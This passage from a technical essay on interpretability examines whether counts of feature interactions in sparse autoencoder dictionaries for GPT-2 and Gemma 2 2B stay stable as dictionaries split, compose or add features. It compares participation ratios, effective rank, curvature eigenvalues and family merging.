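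The paper counts interactions among the 10,000 features with the most total activation in GPT-2. Of about 50 million possible pairs, 292,361 have a non-negligible strength in the decoder. This strength has almost no correlation (0.06) with how often the two features fire together, while the covariance of ordinary SAE features has a correlation of 0.82. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the pair terms capture composition and not just frequency. But covariance is calculated from joint activations, so it should follow co-occurrence, and meaningless decoder weights could also have a correlation near zero.

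They therefore had GPT-4o-mini score 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs by how well example texts matched the combined concept. About 12 per cent scored above 0.9. One of these pairs combines features for "DNA" and "mod" on the word "modified" in a text about genetically modified trees. However, only pairs with non-negligible interaction strength were scored, and two features active on the same word will often suggest a sensible combination whether or not they interact strongly. Without scores for weakly interacting pairs, it is hard to tell how much the pair terms contribute.

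In a steering experiment, adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline, while the corresponding directions from an ordinary SAE made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. In 21 of 27 such combinations, PolySAE's directions promoted the intended word more than the ordinary SAE's did. But the researchers added only the two linear directions and left out the pair term, so the result supports the features more than their interactions.

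PolySAE's interactions also differ from those of Ma and colleagues in that they describe how features combine to form an activation, not how later layers respond to it. Removing "coffee" from a PolySAE reconstruction would also remove its product with "star", so the additivity residual could be above zero even if the rest of the network were linear. An ordinary SAE that represented the same activation with a single "Starbucks" feature would have no interaction to count. The number of interactions can therefore change with the form of the decoder even at a fixed dictionary size. Koromilas and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 2,000 to 16,000 features for some of their classification tests but report the number of interacting pairs at only one size.

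## Which quantities stay the same when the dictionary changes?

A quantity that describes the network should keep its value when a researcher swaps one dictionary for another. Three kinds of change are useful for testing this: novel features, composition (as with "blue square") and same-direction splits, in which k children replace a parent feature, keep its direction and each fire on a separate share of its tokens. These changes are idealised, because children in trained dictionaries rarely keep the parent's exact direction. A quantity whose value changes under any of the three will probably also change between trained dictionaries.

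### Adding up the effects of a family

Let g list the rates at which an output changes with each entry of the activation vector. A feature with activation f and direction d then has a linear effect on the output of f times the dot product of g and d. Now let k children rebuild the parent's contribution between them:

f₁·d₁ + … + fₖ·dₖ = f·d

Taking the dot product of both sides with g shows that the children's signed effects add up to the parent's. This holds even if the children have different directions, as long as their contributions sum to the parent's contribution.

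For pairs, the counterpart of g is H, the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Two small contributions a and b have a joint effect of aᵀHb, where aᵀ is the vector a written as a row. If a is the total contribution of one family and b the total of another, then

aᵀHb = sum of aᵢᵀHbⱼ over all children i and j

One interaction may become nine, three or one after a split, but the signed total is the same in each case. Li's rule for converting one dictionary's table of connections into another's generalizes this, since its matrices M and N specify which sums to take.

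The children's absolute effects don't always add up to the parent's. If two children fire on the same token with effects of +5 and −3, the parent's effect is 2, but the children's absolute values add up to 8. When the children fire on separate tokens, the result depends on whether the researcher averages before or after taking absolute values. Suppose a parent's effect is +5 on half of its tokens and −5 on the other half, and each half gets its own child. Averaged over all the parent's tokens, the children's effects are +2.5 and −2.5. Their absolute values add up to 5, but the parent's average is 0. If the researcher takes absolute values on each token before averaging, the parent's total and the children's combined total are both 5. Sarkar and Deka's attribution score takes absolute values first, so a clean split preserves its total over a family.

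Composition also preserves the linear sum, but it moves joint effects to a different place. If a composed feature contributes w = u + v, its second-order effect is

½wᵀHw = ½uᵀHu + uᵀHv + ½vᵀHv

The middle term was the interaction of "blue" and "square" and is now part of a single feature's effect. The total over the whole table stays the same if it includes each feature's effect with itself, but the total over pairs of different features changes.

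Novel features change the sums by adding contributions that used to be part of the reconstruction error, so a total that includes the error term stays the same. Leaving the error term out can change the total substantially. In Li's interventions, the features that switched on or off in the next layer together produced a change typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own change in activation, and the change in the error term cancelled the excess.

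These rules are exact only when the effects are linear or bilinear. In the toy network of negation and praise, H is zero on all three tokens because ReLU has no curvature away from its threshold, yet removing the features reveals an interaction of −1.3. When researchers measure effects by removing features, the sum has to include the larger sets of features that J covers. A preserved sum also gives only the strength of a family's effect, not the number of separate effects.

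### Effective numbers of features

An effective number answers "how many?" without a threshold by giving weak items less weight. The entropy-based count of Bereska and colleagues is one, but it grows k-fold when every feature splits evenly into k. The participation ratio has the same problem. For scores s₁ to sₘ it is

(s₁ + … + sₘ)² / (s₁² + … + sₘ²)

which equals 4 for four equal scores. An even split replaces each score s with k scores of s/k. The numerator stays the same, while each s² in the denominator becomes k·(s/k)², or s²/k. The ratio is therefore k times as large.

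Sarkar and Deka found that the participation ratio of their attribution scores stayed at about 280 as the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries grew 64-fold. If every feature had split evenly, the ratio would have risen to about 17,900. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee a flat value, and the result is a finding about these dictionaries. One explanation is that the most influential features mostly did not split and the new features were weak. Adding 10,000 features to 280 equally strong ones, each with a thousandth of their score, raises the ratio only to about 300. A small sample could also hide splitting, because if a feature fires at only three of the measured positions, at most three of the features it splits into can be active there.

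It is somewhat unclear what the 280 refers to. In the main text, the ratio is calculated from the features' scores, but an appendix describes it as a projection onto perpendicular directions. If the appendix is right, splitting a feature into several with the same direction could not have changed the ratio, and the fact that it stayed flat would be much less informative.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they reclassify one species as two. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, describe a family of diversity measures by Leinster and Cobbold that takes the similarity of species into account. Let pᵢ be the share of species i, and let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity of species i and j, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The diversity of order q is

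(sum of pᵢ·zᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where zᵢ = sum of Zᵢⱼ·pⱼ over all j

Here zᵢ is the average similarity between species i and a randomly chosen individual. A higher order q gives less weight to rare species, and the case q = 1 is defined as a limit. If different species have zero similarity, order 1 gives the entropy-based count and order 2 gives the participation ratio. Both counts grow k-fold because the similarity between siblings is set to zero.

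*Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that merging identical species leaves the diversity of every order unchanged. In one of its examples, three species have shares of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, and a revised classification splits the largest into halves. The participation ratio rises from 2.17 to 3.57. If the two halves have a similarity of 0.9, the diversity of order 2 rises only to 2.26. Dictionaries of increasing size are much like surveys that record genus, then species, then subspecies. According to the book, diversity rises with each finer survey, but only by as much as the members of each group differ.

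To use this for features, a researcher has to define similarity. If similarity means firing on the same tokens, the children of a clean split have nothing in common and the count still grows k-fold. If it means having the same direction, the split leaves the count unchanged. A closely related option is the effective rank. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total effect, for example its share of the attribution scores, and let dᵢ have length 1. The effect-weighted sum of directions is

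G = p₁·d₁d₁ᵀ + … + pₘ·dₘdₘᵀ

Each eigenvalue of G gives the share of the effect along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank applies the entropy-based count to these eigenvalues instead of to the features. A same-direction split replaces p·ddᵀ with k terms of (p/k)·ddᵀ, which add up to the original term, so G and its effective rank stay the same. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proves an equivalent result for any collection of items with a suitable similarity measure, and with cosine similarity the score is the effective rank of G. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. The order-2 score is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues, which equals the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 when squared cosines measure similarity.

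Children that only roughly keep their parent's direction change the effective rank. Two equal children with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other have an effective rank of 1.22. Two children at the cutoff for a family in the GPT-2 dictionaries each have a similarity of 0.7 to the parent. If they have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is 0.49 and their effective rank is 1.76.

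Composition changes the number too. Suppose the six directions in the colour-and-shape example are perpendicular and all combinations are equally common and equally influential. Replacing the simple features with composed ones then raises the entropy-based count from 6 to 9 but lowers the effective rank from 6 to 4.76. The effective rank also can't exceed the length of the activation vector, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small, so it can't measure how many features a network uses if there are many more features than dimensions.

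Leinster and Cobbold's measures could also apply to pairs of features, with the similarity of two pairs defined as the product of the two feature similarities. If two interacting features each split into three children, and children of the same feature have a similarity of 0.9, the diversity of order 2 is about 1.15 whether all nine pairs interact equally or only the three matching pairs do. The measure barely grows with the dictionary, but it also hardly distinguishes these two very different patterns of interaction.

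### Causal dimensionality

Researchers can also define an effective number without using a dictionary at all. Sarkar and Deka's causal dimensionality starts from the matrix J(x), which contains the rate at which the model's score for each possible next token changes with each entry of the activation vector. They average over text to get

Σ = average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

For a small step v in activation space, vᵀΣv is the average squared change in the scores. Causal dimensionality is the effective rank of Σ, so it is roughly the number of perpendicular directions in which a small change affects the output. Its definition doesn't involve features, so splitting, composition and novel features can't change it. In Gemma 2 2B it can be at most 2,304, the number of entries in the activation vector.

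Calculating Σ exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes for every input, so Sarkar and Deka estimated its effective rank from their dictionaries. They fitted a curve that levels off,

N(m) = κ·(1 − e^(−m/τ))

to the number of features above the threshold in the four largest dictionaries. The estimated plateau κ is 1,990, with a 95 per cent bootstrap interval of 545 to 5,130. More than half of that interval lies above the maximum of 2,304. They consider the ratio of κ to the length of the activation vector more reliable, because it is 0.86 with this curve and 0.77 with another. But 2,304 is a fixed number, so the ratio is exactly as uncertain as κ, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.23.

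The data also stop short of the plateau. In the largest dictionary, the count was about 70 per cent of the predicted limit and still rising quickly. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 2.6 million features. For the smallest dictionary in the fit, which has 131,072 features, the curve predicts a count of about 275, but the actual count was 532.

Causal dimensionality doesn't depend on the dictionary, but this way of estimating it does, and the plateau probably wouldn't equal the number of directions even with more data. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that several features can pass the threshold along the same direction. When they replaced the 16,384 learned output directions with random ones, 225 features still passed, compared with 328 before, so the count depends only partly on the directions. Their convergence proof assumes that the features eventually cover every influential direction,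 that attribution ranks the features correctly and that none is dead. Further splitting could still push influential features below a fixed threshold.

Causal dimensionality concerns single directions because J contains only first derivatives. Let a and b be two entries of an activation vector, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A network whose only output is the product ab has J = (b, a), and the average of JᵀJ is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. A network with two outputs, a and b, gives the same matrix. Both networks therefore have a causal dimensionality of 2, although the first network's output is entirely an interaction and the second network has no interactions.

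### Counting curvature instead of pairs

Second derivatives provide a similar count for pairs. If D contains the feature directions as columns, the second-order joint effect of features i and j is dᵢᵀHdⱼ per unit of activation, and the table of all these effects is

DᵀHD

Sylvester's law of inertia states that changing the coordinates of such a table does not change how many positive and how many negative eigenvalues it has. The output curves upwards along a combination of features with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. The two numbers add up to the table's rank, so the rank does not change either.

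The product ab shows how this differs from counting pairs. The matrix of its second derivatives has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. The following dictionaries all describe the same two-dimensional space.

| Feature directions | Pairs with a joint effect | Eigenvalues | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, a + b | 3 | 3, 0, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b, a − b | 0 | 2, −2 | 1 | 1 |

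The last dictionary has no interacting pairs because the product is a difference of two squares, one for each feature. The output still curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another, and choosing different features can't remove that.

Sylvester's law covers changes between coordinate systems of the same size, but it extends to dictionaries with more features than dimensions, provided they span activation space. Let p be the dimension of the largest subspace of activation space where H curves upwards. Feature activations can produce every vector in that subspace, so DᵀHD has at least p positive eigenvalues. Now suppose DᵀHD is positive on a q-dimensional space of activation patterns. Every nonzero pattern in it produces a nonzero vector, because the zero vector has no curvature. These vectors therefore form a q-dimensional subspace where H curves upwards, so q is at most p. The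 same argument works for the negative eigenvalues, so each extra feature adds a zero eigenvalue.

Same-direction splits therefore never change the rank of the table or the signs of its eigenvalues. Composition can change both if the composed features no longer span the same space. The nine colour-shape directions span only five of the original six dimensions, because any combination of them changes total colour and total shape by the same amount. Losing that one dimension can lower the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues by at most one each. Novel features raise the rank only while the dictionary doesn't yet span the space. The 98,304-feature dictionary for GPT-2 Small has about 4.8 billion possible pairs, but its table has at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues, as does the table for a dictionary of any other size. Similarly, the table of days and offsets in the weekday example needed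 two products for any number of tiles, and a table of this kind always has two positive and two negative eigenvalues.

In practice, measuring the rank still requires a threshold for which eigenvalues are too small to count. Researchers calculate second derivatives with limited precision and average them over a limited sample of text, so eigenvalues that should be exactly zero come out slightly positive or negative. Without a threshold, the measured rank is close to the maximum for almost any network. But the size of the eigenvalues does depend on the dictionary. If every feature splits into k children with the same direction, each eigenvalue of DᵀHD becomes k times as large. For example, values of 3, −1 and 0.01, where 0.01 is noise, become 300, −100 and 1 after a split into 100. With a threshold of 0.5, the count rises from two to three because it now includes the noise value.

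It helps to weight the table by how much the features vary. Let F be the covariance matrix of the feature activations and C the covariance matrix of the activation vector. If the dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, then

C = D·F·Dᵀ

and the weighted table F^½·DᵀHD·F^½ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as H·C, which contains no features. A fixed threshold on these values gives the same count for every such dictionary. With real dictionaries the counts would differ slightly because of reconstruction errors. The threshold is still a choice, but it no longer has a different meaning at each dictionary size.

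Each H is also specific to one output and one activation vector, so the counts can differ between tokens. In a ReLU network, H is zero almost everywhere, so researchers would have to average over larger changes in the activations. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of many features, which may have no simple description. Researchers can tell from the eigenvalues that the output depends on about two products, but not that the products involve weekdays.

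### Merging families before counting

Researchers can keep the feature names by merging matched features into families and counting interactions between families. A same-direction split doesn't change this count if all the resulting features end up in the same family. Sorting thousands of features by hand isn't feasible, so the count depends on the automatic method used to group them.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the tokens on which they are most active. Each feature is represented as a distribution over the model's activation vectors on those tokens, with more weight where the feature is stronger. The distance between two features is the optimal transport distance between their distributions, which is the least total movement of weight needed to turn one into the other. Multiplying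 all of a feature's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance, so features from different layers or dictionaries can be compared.

Cao and colleagues tested the method across layers, not across dictionary sizes. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model judged 58.6 per cent of the matched features similar, compared with 27.2 per cent for the best alternative method. Between the first and last layers, it judged 34.8 per cent similar, compared with 11.6 per cent for the best alternative. In GPT-2, the advantage between neighbouring layers was much smaller, at 68.2 against 66.2 per cent. Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured the model's loss. For the two neighbouring Gemma layers, the loss was between 2.7477 and 2.7480 with every method, so this test gives little evidence about whether the matched features have the same effects.

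The same distances can be used to shrink a graph by grouping its nodes. Cao and colleagues reduced graphs of 200 nodes to 20 groups. To check the groups, they had a language model describe half of a group's members and then pick out another member from a mixed list. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time for Gemma and 74 per cent for GPT-2, about two percentage points more than with groups based on feature directions. The number of possible pairs fell from 19,900 to 190, but only because the researchers had chosen 20 groups in advance. A count after merging is informative only if the number of groups comes from the data, for example from a limit on how much the members of a group may differ.

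Composed features are also hard to assign to families. A "blue square" feature belongs with both "blue" and "square", and the matching rule of Leask and colleagues would link it to both. All six simple features and all nine composed ones would then form a single family, leaving no interactions between families to count.

The main objection to merging is that siblings can have different effects, as the two "green" features do. Both fire on the word "green", so a method based on active tokens may well merge them. Comparing feature directions doesn't resolve this either. Sarkar and Deka compared features above their threshold with similar features below it and found no difference in the length of their directions or in their average similarity to other features. In Cao and colleagues' own test with sums of two digits, close siblings all concern addition, but some respond only when the first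 number is 5, for example. Volunteers who compared the matches without knowing which method had produced them clearly preferred the new method, but they judged when the features fire, not what they cause.

Whether to merge a family should therefore depend on the joint effects of its pairs. Suppose two families have three children each and the nine cross-family pairs are equally common. If every pair has a joint effect of 10, the family average is also 10 and merging loses nothing. If three matching pairs have an effect of 30 and the others have none, the average is still 10. The square of that average is 100, but the average squared effect is 300, so the merged interaction accounts for a third of the squared effect. A researcher could merge a family only when this share is high, and publish the share along with the count.

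Features near the border between two families need similar care. Cao and colleagues prove that a feature's group assignment is reliable if the error in its estimated distribution is less than half the difference between its distances to the nearest and second-nearest groups. They recommend leaving features ungrouped when this difference is small. It would be more honest to count once with these features merged and once with them separate, and report the range instead of a single number.

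The table lists how each quantity responds to the three changes.

| Quantity | Same-direction split into k | Composition | Novel features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | About k² times as many | Changes | Rises |
| Entropy-based count and participation ratio | k times as large if the split is even | Changes | Changes, but only slightly if they are weak |
| Sum of signed linear or bilinear effects | Same | Same if each feature's effect with itself is included | Same if the error term is included |
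| Sum of absolute effects | Same if siblings never fire together and averaging comes last | Can fall | Can rise |
| Effective rank of effect-weighted directions | Same | Changes | Can change |
| Similarity-sensitive diversity | Same if siblings have a similarity of 1 | Changes | Can change |
| Rank and signs of DᵀHD | Same | Same if the features span the same space | Same if the old features already spanned the space |
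| Interactions after merging families | Same if all siblings are merged | Depends on the grouping | Can rise |
| Causal dimensionality, as defined | Same | Same | Same |
| Causal dimensionality, estimated from feature counts | Can change | Can change | Can change |
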